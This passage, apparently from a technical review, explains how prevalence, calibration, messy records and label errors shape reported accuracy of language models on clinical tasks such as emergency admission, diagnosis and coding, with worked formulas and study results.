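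The comparison with the resident changed even more. On the 200 balanced visits, the resident was right about admission 73.5% of the time and GPT-4-turbo up to 69%. At real admission rates, the gap grew from 4.5 points to 25. This was partly because the model's low specificity now reduced its accuracy more, but also because the resident's specificity rose from 74% to 90% and sensitivity fell from 73% to 63%. Without that shift, the resident's accuracy would have been about 74% instead of 83%. A doctor working through a natural sample may recommend admission less often after noticing that most patients go home, whereas the model saw each visit on its own. This is only a guess, because there was just one resident.

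The model and the resident also made different kinds of errors, which accuracy doesn't show. With prompt C, its best for this question, GPT-4-turbo missed 6 of the 238 patients the hospital decided to admit, while the resident missed 87. But the model recommended 417 unnecessary admissions and the resident 79. The model's errors are preferable only if a missed admission is more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary one (338 more unnecessary admissions for 81 fewer misses). Some doctors might accept that ratio, but the department would have to find 649 beds instead of 238. The model may have been more useful for deciding who could go home, since 98% of its recommendations against admission were right, compared with 89% of the resident's.

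Antibiotics were the only question on which GPT-4-turbo was more accurate than the resident, by 83% to 78%. Never prescribing them would also have scored 83%. The model was better than that rule because it found about half of the patients who had received antibiotics, but the two had the same accuracy. Choosing a prompt by its accuracy on the balanced set would also have made accuracy at real rates slightly worse. Prompt A was the best of the four for antibiotics on the balanced set but the worst at real rates, because it found more of the positive cases and also raised more false alarms.

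GPT-3.5-turbo did much worse. With prompt A it recommended admission for 951 of the 1,000 patients, and its accuracy was 29%. Williams and colleagues report that, averaged over the three questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 24 points below the resident and GPT-4-turbo scored 8 points below. Those averages appear to use the best prompt for each question, so the gap would probably be larger in a hospital that used one simple prompt throughout.

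A model that predicts too many positives can still have a high positive predictive value when most patients in the test set are positive. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* reports a positive predictive value of 81% for admission when GPT-4o had the fullest information. Its specificity was only 21%, but the predictive value was high because the hospital had admitted 173 of the 221 patients. Admitting all of them would have given a predictive value of 78%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the predictive value would be about 27% at San Francisco's admission rate.

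### Why models say yes too often

Williams and colleagues call the models "overly cautious". Whether caution is excessive depends on what each kind of error costs. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, use a standard formula from decision analysis for the probability above which a doctor should treat:

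> treatment threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Harm is what a patient without the disease loses by being treated, and benefit is what a patient with the disease gains. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold for treatment is a 10% chance of disease, and a good doctor will treat many people who turn out not to have it. A zero-shot prompt such as prompt A contains no threshold, so the model's answers reflect whatever balance between harm and benefit its training produced.

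Liu and colleagues looked for that balance in four open-weight models by asking them to classify each of 768 women as having a high or low risk of diabetes, based on her records. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could separate the women with the disease from those without it with an AUROC of about 0.83, which matches conventional prediction models. Yet when the prompt did not mention costs, the smaller Llama model called 51% of the women without the disease high-risk, so its cutoff was poor even though its internal activity contained good information about risk.

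One possible remedy is to state in the prompt how much weight to give each type of error. The team tried 11 ratios between the weight of a missed case and that of a false alarm, each in three wordings. The answers moved in the right direction and in the right order as each weight rose in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. These models are small and far from the current frontier, so a stronger one may follow such instructions better. In San Francisco, the instruction "only if absolutely required" raised GPT-4-turbo's specificity for admission from 24% to 40% on the balanced set, but most of the false alarms remained.

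Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *Sense and Sensitivity*, a study in which five models and ten physicians judged written scenarios. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, although GPT-4o's overall accuracy (91.7%) was slightly higher than the physicians' (90.5%). One explanation the researchers offer is that companies train models to be generally helpful and harmless, without weighing the costs of tests and visits. This is plausible, because developers hear more about missed emergencies than about unnecessary appointments, but the study did not test it.

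Newer models do not all err in this direction. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti et al., 2026) compared seven models' admission decisions with those of physicians on 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. Qwen 3 admitted too many patients, with a sensitivity of about 79% and a specificity of about 57%. GPT-5 in its instant mode admitted too few, with a sensitivity below 25% and a specificity of about 85%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most even results, with a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 76%.

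A model can be more cautious in one kind of decision than in another. All seven models, including GPT-5 instant, rated patients as more urgent on average than the physicians had, so the same model could overstate urgency and still send too many people home.

At San Francisco's admission rate, Claude Sonnet 4's figures would give an accuracy of about 76%, well above GPT-4-turbo's 58%. But the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on prevalence, would rise only from 71% to 75.5%. Most of the apparent progress would therefore come from a different balance of errors. (The comparison is rough, because the hospitals and their notes differ.)

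The prompt can also shift the balance. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, found that yes-or-no classifications varied considerably with the prompting strategy. Worked examples can reduce the number of diagnoses a model lists. In *EarlyDx* (2026), GPT-5.5 listed 3.43 diagnoses per emergency visit zero-shot and 2.21 after seeing a few examples, and a Claude model went from 5.78 to 2.76. Their overall scores stayed low, so the examples did not teach the models to choose the right diagnoses.

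### Ranking patients without a cutoff

A few months before the San Francisco admission study, the same group published a much more favourable result. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the histories of two emergency patients at a time and asked which was sicker. The reference standard was the five-level urgency score that staff had assigned on arrival. GPT-4 chose correctly in 89% of 10,000 pairs. On a subset of 500 pairs, GPT-4 scored 88% and a resident physician scored 86%.

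The two studies are compatible. Choosing the sicker of two patients requires no cutoff, so a model that would admit both can still rank them correctly. Like the AUROC, the pair test doesn't depend on a cutoff, while performance on the admission test also depends on the model's cutoff for admitting patients.

The pairs were balanced too, with 1,000 for each of the ten possible combinations of two different urgency levels. Accuracy was 100% for the most urgent level against the least urgent, but 75% for the second level against the third and 68% for the fourth against the fifth. Real departments see few patients at the most and least urgent levels. When the team weighted the ten results by how often each combination would occur naturally, overall accuracy fell from 89% to 83%.

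*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, tested GPT-5-mini on 228,104 children's visits, paired at random in their natural mix of acuity levels. The model was 73% accurate, compared with 89% for adults, but the two figures weight the pairs differently. The adult figure counts all ten combinations of levels equally, while half of the children's pairs combined the two middle levels, urgent and less urgent, where accuracy was only 65%. With equal weights, the children's result would be about 81%, which is 8 points below the adult one. With each study's natural mix, the gap is 10 points. This is still a weakness, especially as the model was newer than the one tested on adults. GPT-5-mini also tended to choose the younger child as the sicker one.

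### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

A hospital could avoid the model's own cutoff by asking for a probability and setting the threshold itself. That works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among patients given a 10% risk, about 10% have the outcome. The AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the patients, which stays the same even if every probability is halved.

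A common summary is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts patients into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and reality, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

> calibration error = Σ ( patients in bin / all patients ) × | average prediction − observed rate |

*MedJev* tested a nine-billion-parameter model of the same name, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its developers had adapted it to notes from the hospital whose patients they tested it on, so it is only partly comparable to a general-purpose model. Using data from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, at least as good as conventional models trained on up to 1,000 labelled cases. But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died. The calibration error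 was 0.286, exactly the difference between those two figures, so the model must have overestimated the risk in practically every bin of predicted risk.

The general-purpose model underneath it, Qwen3.5-9B, is a closer parallel. It ranked patients nearly as well (0.899) and had an even larger calibration error, 0.426. *ViSTA* (2026), which tested similar small models, explains that this happens because an unadapted model's answer probabilities have not been fitted to clinical outcomes or their prevalence. A preference for one answer can therefore produce extreme probabilities.

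Testing on exam questions alone would have missed this problem. MedJev's calibration error was 0.03 to 0.06 on three sets of medical questions, compared with 0.08 to 0.29 on five yes-or-no patient outcomes. A multiple-choice question always has one right answer among four or five, so the format gives the base rate. A patient's record does not include the base rate for an outcome, such as the fact that 97 out of 100 such patients survive.

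The remedy is fairly simple. Platt scaling, the method used in MedJev, converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits two numbers, a and b, to local patients whose outcomes are known:

> corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

The number a makes the predictions more or less extreme, and b moves them all up or down. As long as a is positive, the ranking of patients by predicted risk does not change. If only the prevalence differs, adjusting b is enough. For example, a model calibrated on a balanced set needs b = ln(0.25), or −1.39, at 20% prevalence, which lowers a predicted risk of 80% to 50%.

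In MedJev, this correction cut the calibration error for death from 0.286 to 0.007. According to the abstract, 50 to 200 labelled cases are enough for this, but the results section reports larger errors at those sizes. The error was about 0.03 with 50 cases, and between 0.014 and 0.064 with 200 cases across the yes-or-no outcomes, so reaching 0.007 probably took more than 200 cases. With a death rate of 2.6%, about a quarter of random samples of 50 patients would contain no deaths, which makes it impossible to estimate the death rate from them. For death, an error of 0.03 would also be no better than predicting that every patient survives, which has an error of 0.026.

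The Brier score has a similar weakness. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Giving every patient the average risk π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for an outcome that affects half the patients and 0.05 for one that affects 5%. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict which emergency patients would go to intensive care within a day. GPT-3.5 had a Brier score of 0.06, close to the 0.04 of a locally trained model, although its AUROC of 0.517 was little better than guessing. GPT-4 ranked patients better (AUROC 0.602) but had a much worse Brier score (0.219). GPT-3.5's low Brier score probably reflects low predictions for a rare outcome more than any ability to identify who was at risk.

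### When sensitivity and specificity move as well

Accuracy, predictive values, the Brier score and calibration all depend on prevalence, even if the model performs the same on each kind of patient. Sensitivity and specificity do not, because sensitivity is calculated only among patients with the condition and specificity only among those without it. The AUROC does not either, because it compares pairs of patients, one from each group. The San Francisco results converted so well from one prevalence to another for this reason, and because both samples were drawn at random from the same positive and negative visits.

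When prevalence differs between hospitals, the mix of patients usually differs too. The lung-clot model finds 95% of textbook clots and 60% of the others, so its sensitivity depends on the share of textbook cases. Its specificity can likewise depend on which other conditions patients have. Suppose that, among patients without a clot, the model correctly rules one out in 50% of those with pneumonia, which can look similar, and in 90% of the rest. One department scans only when the doctor is quite worried, so 80% of its clots are textbook cases and half of its patients without a clot have pneumonia. The model's sensitivity there is 88% and its specificity is 70%. A second department scans freely, so only 40% of its clots are textbook cases and 20% of its patients without a clot have pneumonia. There, the same model has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 82%.

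If 8% of the second department's patients have a clot, the first department's figures would give a predicted accuracy of 71% and a predicted positive predictive value of 20%. The true values would be higher, at 81% and 26%. However, the model would be less safe than predicted, because it would miss 26% of the clots instead of 12%.

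## Messy records and unreliable reference answers

A vignette gives the patient's pulse once, in a full sentence, and its author knows the right diagnosis, whereas a hospital record may give the pulse five times or not at all, and the diagnosis on file may be wrong. Missing tests, copied text, abbreviations, contradictions and irrelevant details are input noise, which makes the task harder and the model's answers worse. Errors in the reference standard are label noise, which doesn't affect the answers but causes some correct ones to be counted as wrong. Both usually lower the reported score.

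### Abdominal pain in 2,400 real patients

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built a test from real patient records, and several later teams have reused it. It covers 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, with acute abdominal pain. Appendicitis accounted for 957 cases, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) for 648, pancreatitis for 538 and diverticulitis (inflamed small pouches in the bowel wall) for 257. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a research database whose rules did not let the team send data to outside companies, so they tested five open-weight models based on Llama 2, all far weaker than today's models.

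In one version of the test, the models received the history, physical examination, relevant laboratory results and reports of abdominal scans all at once. Four hospital doctors reviewed 80 of the same patients, 20 with each disease, and diagnosed about 89% of them correctly. The models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower.

In the other version, the model started with only the history and had to request everything else. Three of the five models could follow this procedure, and all three did worse than when they received everything.

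| Model | Everything supplied | Model requests tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Part of this loss of 11 to 13 points came from poor requests. OASST, for example, requested pancreatic enzyme tests, the main blood tests for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of the patients with the disease.

Llama 2 Chat was sometimes more accurate with less information. Its accuracy rose by 21.6 points on pancreatitis when it received only the history and laboratory results, and by 18.5 points on cholecystitis when it received only the history and scan reports. A doctor could not use this to improve diagnosis, because choosing the most helpful test requires already knowing the disease. Changing the order of the examination, laboratory results and scans also changed accuracy, by up to 18.0 points for Llama 2 Chat, 7.9 for OASST and 5.4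 for WizardLM. These are the largest changes for any one disease, so overall accuracy probably changed less.

Some of these weaknesses were specific to the models of the time. They could process only about 2,400 words, so the team had them summarise longer records. They also often failed to identify whether a laboratory value was below, within or above the normal range printed beside it. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low values. Accuracy generally improved when the team removed all normal results. Abbreviations do not seem to have reduced accuracy, since the models did worse when the team spelled them out.

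The records were also cleaner than real hospital records. Hager and colleagues left out patients whose history already included the diagnosis, kept only the first result of each laboratory test and removed the radiologists' conclusions. The poor scores therefore came from fairly orderly records of four common diseases.

### Newer models on similar records

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, gave the same test to newer open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both scored about 0.88 out of 1 zero-shot on the main disease. The team's own model, trained on other MIMIC-IV records, scored 0.89, so the extra training made almost no difference on this task.

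*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models that, unlike those above, had to request tests. On 546 admissions covering 12 diseases, drawn from the same database, GPT-OSS-120B reached 86.1%, GLM-5 89.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 91.7%. On the four abdominal diseases alone, their averages were between 91% and 96%, compared with 46% to 55% for the 2024 models. The patients and scoring rules differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of about 40 points.

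Bao and colleagues also built a system, Decision2Care, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Its accuracy was 86.5%, and 14 changes to the wording, the order of the options or the format of the record shifted it by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. Removing the two pancreatic enzymes from the record lowered accuracy on pancreatitis by 54 points, but removing the scan reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. The number of missing items in a record is therefore a poor guide to how much harder the case has become.

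*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.4% accuracy for a system that chose its own tests, compared with 88.8% for doctors who diagnosed the same 80 patients. The difference is about one patient, so this is a tie. The result is also not zero-shot, because the system could look up lessons from more than 2,000 other patients in the dataset. In a separate evaluation on 400 patients, accuracy was 9.1 points lower on average without those lessons.

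### Adding one kind of noise at a time

A hospital dataset differs from a set of vignettes in many ways, so researchers isolate the effect of one kind of noise by adding it to questions a model has already answered and measuring the change in score.

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of US medical licensing questions. The sentence used a medical term from a wrong answer in an unrelated context, for instance by mentioning that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer or that an aunt's friend carries candy for low blood sugar. Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The average loss was about 4% for proprietary models and 11% for general open-weight ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

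In the published examples, GPT-4o treated the added sentence as a hint. That is reasonable on an exam, where almost every sentence is there for a reason. A model might give an odd remark less weight in a hospital note, where many sentences have nothing to do with the diagnosis, but the experiment did not test this.

The size of the loss also depends on how the sentence is chosen. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote eight candidate sentences for every wrong option and kept the one that most misled a reference model. Nine open-weight models lost 19 to 32 points with these sentences and 7 to 13 points with the original ones. The larger losses are a worst case, because sentences in real medical records aren't chosen to mislead a model.

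Irrelevant text can also raise a score. In the same paper, four models averaged about 65% on the plain questions, 41% when an added sentence pointed to a wrong option, and 78.5% when it pointed to the correct one. Irrelevant details in a real record could push a model towards or away from the correct answer, so their average effect should be smaller than in a test where every added sentence favours a wrong answer.

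*Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) adds typing errors to questions about medical images by adding, deleting, swapping or replacing letters. It reports that GPT-5-Mini, the most robust model in the comparison, lost only 2.5% in accuracy.

Gourabathina and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' descriptions in more emotional or more hesitant language. The emotional version lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. No rewrite lowered MedGemma-27B's accuracy by more than 3.6 points, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

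Rewriting a case might change its medical facts, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and the two most sensitive models lost 13 and 14, while physicians gained 0.8. The physicians were stable partly because the team selected cases for that stability. But the models' losses are evidence that wording alone can change their advice.

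*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on the same vital signs presented as structured data, as fixed sentences or in the varied wording of real notes. Most models could find a single value more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on questions that required them to compare or count values. Performance dropped with note-style wording, but those versions were also two to three times as long as the others, so length may have caused part of the drop.

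Making a record longer seems to do little harm when the added text is repetitive. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) padded the records of 300 hospital admissions until up to half of the text was redundant, then asked models to summarise each stay. Copied notes and boilerplate barely affected the summaries. AI-written summaries of earlier notes made them slightly worse, by about 0.5 points on a five-point accuracy scale when the most text was added.

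A single misleading phrase was more harmful. When the team added a diagnosis unsupported by the record, worded only as a possibility, the main model repeated it in 16% to 25% of its summaries. The usual measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

**Missing or contradictory evidence.** *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs each answerable question about a hospital database with a similar one that has no answer. One unanswerable question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above a limit, but the only dose was given an hour before the rise. A model passes such a question if it reports that there is no answer and has found the evidence for this. Seven large models averaged 62.2% success on the answerable questions and 37.9% on the unanswerable ones. Telling them to check the evidence changed success on the unanswerable questions by between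 −0.5 and +6.1 points.

Both results came from the same database, but the task changed from finding a value to noticing that there is none, so this 24-point gap does not measure how much messy data lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. Failing to notice a missing value is still a serious weakness, because a plausible but false insulin dose is more dangerous than a blank.

### Poor reports and human readers

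People also do worse with poor records, so a low score on messy data does not show that a model handles such data badly. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 vs. radiologists*, collected CT reports from five hospitals for 1,494 patients with a tumour in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. GPT-4 and six radiologists read only the written reports and chose among four types of tumour, with pathology as the reference standard. Two other radiologists had rated the quality of each report while looking at the images.

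| Reader | Low-quality reports (378) | Medium (491) | High (625) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.8% | 73.5% | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Senior radiologists | 51.1% | 76.2% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Attending radiologists | 35.7% | 67.6% | 79.4% | 64.5% |
| Residents | 22.0% | 66.3% | 76.1% | 59.2% |

GPT-4 scored 20 points lower on the low-quality reports than on the high-quality ones, but the senior radiologists scored 36 points lower, and all six radiologists did worse than GPT-4 on the low-quality reports. In a hospital with only high-quality reports, GPT-4 would be about 6 points behind the seniors. If half the reports were low-quality, its accuracy would fall to about 71%, but it would be nearly 2 points ahead of the seniors. Low-quality reports can therefore lower a model's score while improving how it compares with doctors.

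The residents' 22% calls for some caution because it is below the 25% that guessing among four types would give. They may have left unclear cases undecided or leaned towards one wrong type. Radiologists also normally look at the images, so the comparison tests diagnosis from a poor report alone and doesn't show who would diagnose better in practice. The poor reports may also have described tumours that were harder to classify, in which case report quality explains only part of each fall in score.

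### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose a task has two possible answers. The model is truly right with probability a, the label is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent. The model gets credit when both it and the label are right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with only two options they then agree. Therefore

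> observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a = 0.90 and e = 0.10, the observed accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A perfect model would score only 0.90.

When a question has two possible answers and label errors are independent of the model's errors, wrong labels lower measured accuracy by e(2a − 1), where a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of labels that are wrong. The drop is larger for more accurate models and zero for a model that guesses at random, so label errors also make models look more alike. With 10% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 95% and 85% are measured as 86% and 78%. When there are many possible diagnoses, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, and measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e).

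The lower disease rate could explain the lung-clot model's fall from 82.5% to 76.5%, and label noise could explain the further fall to 71%. Suppose the hospital took the answers for its 4,000 patients from billing codes, which were wrong for 10% of patients with clots and 10% of patients without them. The expected score would then be 0.765 × 0.90 + 0.235 × 0.10, or 71.2%, even if the model performed exactly as well on both groups as it did on the vignettes.

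Label errors lower measured sensitivity even more when the condition is rare. If 10% of patients have a clot and 10% of labels are wrong, the codes correctly record a clot in 9% of patients and wrongly record one in another 9%. Half of the recorded clots are false. The model flags 90% of the real clots and 25% of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity is 57.5% instead of 90%.

### When the model and the label make the same mistake

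Independence is often unrealistic. If a radiologist overlooks a small clot, the report says there is none, and the billing code follows the report. A model that reads the same report will probably also answer no and get credit for it. Let w be the share of all cases in which the model and the label are both wrong. For a two-way task,

> observed accuracy = a − e + 2w

If the errors are independent, w is (1 − a)e, which gives the same result as before. If a = 0.90, e = 0.10 and w = 0.06, the observed accuracy is 0.92, higher than the true accuracy of 0.90. In general, label errors raise the score when the model repeats more than half of them.

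A model's answers share errors with the reference answers most directly when the record contains the label. A discharge summary usually states the diagnosis, and a model can copy it whether or not it is right. Hager and colleagues therefore removed the radiologists' conclusions and blanked out remaining mentions of the disease. A language model that supplies or grades the reference answers can cause the same problem if it makes the same mistakes as the tested model.

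### Billing codes, past decisions and graders

**Billing codes** are convenient because a hospital already has them for every patient, but they serve payment as well as medicine. Liao and colleagues scored the same models on the same patients in two ways. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.88 on the main disease and 0.26 on the full list of coded diagnoses, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.88 and 0.24. These are F1 scores, which combine positive predictive value (here called precision) with sensitivity (recall):

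> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a patient has ten codes and the model lists four diagnoses, three of them correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.30 and F1 is 0.43. The model might still have found the disease that brought the patient to hospital, which is a different task from naming every coded condition. The low recall and F1 do not mean that most of its diagnoses, or the codes, were wrong.

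Grouping codes into broader categories can leave out much of the data. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses a language model to judge emergency diagnoses because one such grouping covered only about 30% of them. A missing code is also weak evidence that a diagnosis is unsupported. Liu and colleagues used codes to choose unsupported diagnoses to insert into records, but a clinician who reviewed 24 of them considered only 14 unsupported (58%, Wilson interval 39% to 76%).

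**Past clinicians' decisions** have a different weakness, because they show what a doctor did, which may not have been best. Bao and colleagues had treatments assessed against medical guidelines, and their system's drug orders followed the guidelines more often than the patients' actual care did. A test that scored agreement with that care would have penalised some of the better orders. In the San Francisco emergency study, some of the resident's "errors" were probably reasonable disagreements with the hospital's decisions.

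Graders decide how closely an answer must match the reference to count as correct. Bao and colleagues marked 144 of their own system's answers on cholecystitis cases as wrong, but 103 of those named gallstones without inflammation. Accepting them would raise the system's accuracy on that disease from 78% to 94%. The strict rule is defensible because inflammation affects treatment, but this choice alone could produce a 16-point gap between two tests.

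When several people grade the same case, their disagreement helps to estimate label noise. Gourabathina and colleagues took the majority vote of three physicians as the correct answer, and the physicians matched it 90.5% of the time. Since a split vote has one dissenter out of three, about 28.5% of the votes must have been split. If each physician errs independently with probability d, then

> share of split votes = 3d(1 − d)

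which gives a d of about 10.6%. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three err, which has a probability of 3d² − 2d³, or about 3%. Three graders therefore produce a much better reference standard than one, provided they do not share the same misconceptions.

The physicians' 90.5% is also slightly inflated, because each physician's own vote helped to set the correct answer. Under the same assumptions, they would score about 87% against a majority vote of three other physicians. GPT-4o therefore probably led the physicians by more than the apparent margin of about one point.

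An automated grader's mistakes act like label errors in the same formulas. Liu and colleagues' grader agreed with the clinician on 22 of 24 pairs of summaries, which is encouraging, but the interval around that 92% runs from 74% to 98%. (Earlier, the discussion of chance covered how to correct for such errors statistically.)

### How much of a fall is a real loss of ability

If a team knows the label error rate, it can turn the formula for independent errors round to estimate the true accuracy:

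> a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a model scores 90% on tidy cases with reliable answers and 74% on a hospital dataset where 8% of the labels are wrong. Its true accuracy in the hospital is (0.74 − 0.08)/0.84, or 78.6%. About 11 of the 16 points are therefore a real loss of accuracy, and the other 5 come from wrong labels. To estimate the label error rate, the team can have experts review a random sample of cases without seeing the original labels. Reviewing only the cases where the model was marked wrong would find the label errors that lowered its score but miss those that raised it.

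The 11-point loss matters to patients whatever its cause, but if doctors lose nearly as many points on the same records, the hospital could gain more from better records than from a better model.

Results from later models can also show how much noise a dataset contains. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the recorded diagnosis in 91.7% of the Boston admissions, so at most about 8% of those labels can be wrong, unless the model shared the labels' errors. Four physicians had matched the recorded diagnosis in only 77.6% of 290 such admissions, which alone might have suggested that many more labels were wrong. Llama 2 Chat and the other models in the 2024 test were right about half the time on similar records, so most of their errors came from a lack of ability rather than from noise.

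Current models' errors are harder to interpret because, as a model improves, label mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent errors. With 5% label errors, a model that is truly 70% accurate scores 68%, and nearly all of its apparent errors are its own. A model that is truly 97% accurate scores 92.3%, and more than half of its apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. In the Boston admissions, all the systems did badly on pneumonia, with 37% to 53% correct, although only 21 patients had it. When very different systems fail on the same cases, the team should check the records and labels of those cases before attributing the errors to the models.

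## Results on large clinical datasets, task by task

On the Boston patients with abdominal pain, newer models did far better than those of 2024 without any training for the task. Hospital datasets covering other tasks show that the same model can do well on one task and badly on another, even when it reads the same records, so older disappointing results on other tasks may still hold.

In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues gave five chatbots 300 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the database also used for the abdominal pain test. Each prompt contained the patient's complaints, past illnesses and operations, laboratory results and imaging. The chatbots had to name the main diagnosis, give its billing codes and judge the risk of readmission. The table shows the share of patients for whom four of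 the five chatbots were right.

| Model | Main diagnosis | Billing codes | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 43% | 41% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 85% | 41% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 79% | 15% | 41% |
| OpenAI o3 | 90% | 45% | 71% |

The diagnosis scores may be too high, because a program marked an answer as correct if its wording was similar enough to the recorded diagnosis, and different diseases can have similar names. On the readmission task, exactly half the patients had more than one admission, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would have scored 50%. ChatGPT-4 scored 33%, almost six standard errors lower, which is too large a gap to be chance. Either the model linked the wrong features to readmission or many of its answers fitted neither category. The two models that reason before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 71% and 73%.

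### Reading clinical text

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of text tasks. It covers 87 tasks in nine languages, with 138,472 test samples from 59 collections of clinical text. Of these tasks, 68 use hospital notes or case reports, and the other 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. The team tested 95 models on all 87 tasks.

The best zero-shot score was 44.8 out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both scored 44.2. The score averages several measures, some of them strict, so a score below 50 does not mean that a model was wrong more than half the time. In extraction tasks, a model gets credit for an item only if it also finds all the details attached to it. A model that finds a drug and its dose but misses how often the patient takes it gets no credit for that drug. For summaries and open questions, the measure counts words shared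 with a reference text, so a good answer in different words scores poorly. The ranking of models and methods is more informative than the absolute scores.

Five worked examples in the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, although the team had picked the examples at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. The examples probably helped by showing the models how the data was labelled, since five examples can hardly teach a model any medicine. They could show, for instance, where a symptom begins and ends in a sentence or which of two similar categories to prefer. A good part of the zero-shot shortfall on these tasks therefore probably comes from not knowing the labelling conventions.

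Most models given extra medical training scored no better than general-purpose models of the same family, and some scored much worse. A medical version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 20.2, while the ordinary version scored 29.0.

A follow-up paper, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), tested the common advice to ask a model to work step by step before answering. On the same 87 tasks, this lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. The losses were small for strong models (1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o) and larger for weak ones. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. Four rewordings of the prompts, tried on four open-weight models, gave the same result.

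Part of the loss in weaker models may come from formatting. Some models gave a usable answer less than 90% of the time when they had to reason first, and a correct conclusion in the wrong format gets no credit. The losses also grew with the length of the reasoning, even though the comparison used the same items with and without reasoning. One explanation is that long reasoning strays from the note, which fits the finding that losses were smaller when the reasoning kept to medical terms in the note.

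These results don't mean that reasoning is bad for clinical text. In *BRIDGE*, models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, were among the best. The follow-up instead tested the effect of instructing models to reason, which adds little when a model already does so. A typical clinical study would also not detect a change of two or three points.

Hospitals that cannot send records to an outside company often have to use much smaller models than these. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters at the university hospital in Lausanne. All the patient data were in French, and the models received no examples.

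The easiest task was to connect two planted facts. The team inserted two sentences, far apart, into half of 500 discharge letters. One said that a dinosaur is called Jackson, and the other said that Jackson is purple. The team then asked the models what colour the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small were almost perfect, with F1 scores above 0.99. Small models can evidently search a long medical letter and connect two facts in it.

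The small models did far worse at finding names, dates, addresses and other personal details, which a hospital must remove before it shares a record. Their best overall F1 score was 0.34, compared with 0.94 for an older type of language model that the hospital fine-tuned on 3,010 of its own documents. These two figures seem to be different kinds of average. A plain average over the seven published categories gives 0.39 for the best small model and 0.90 for the fine-tuned one, so the gap is still very large.

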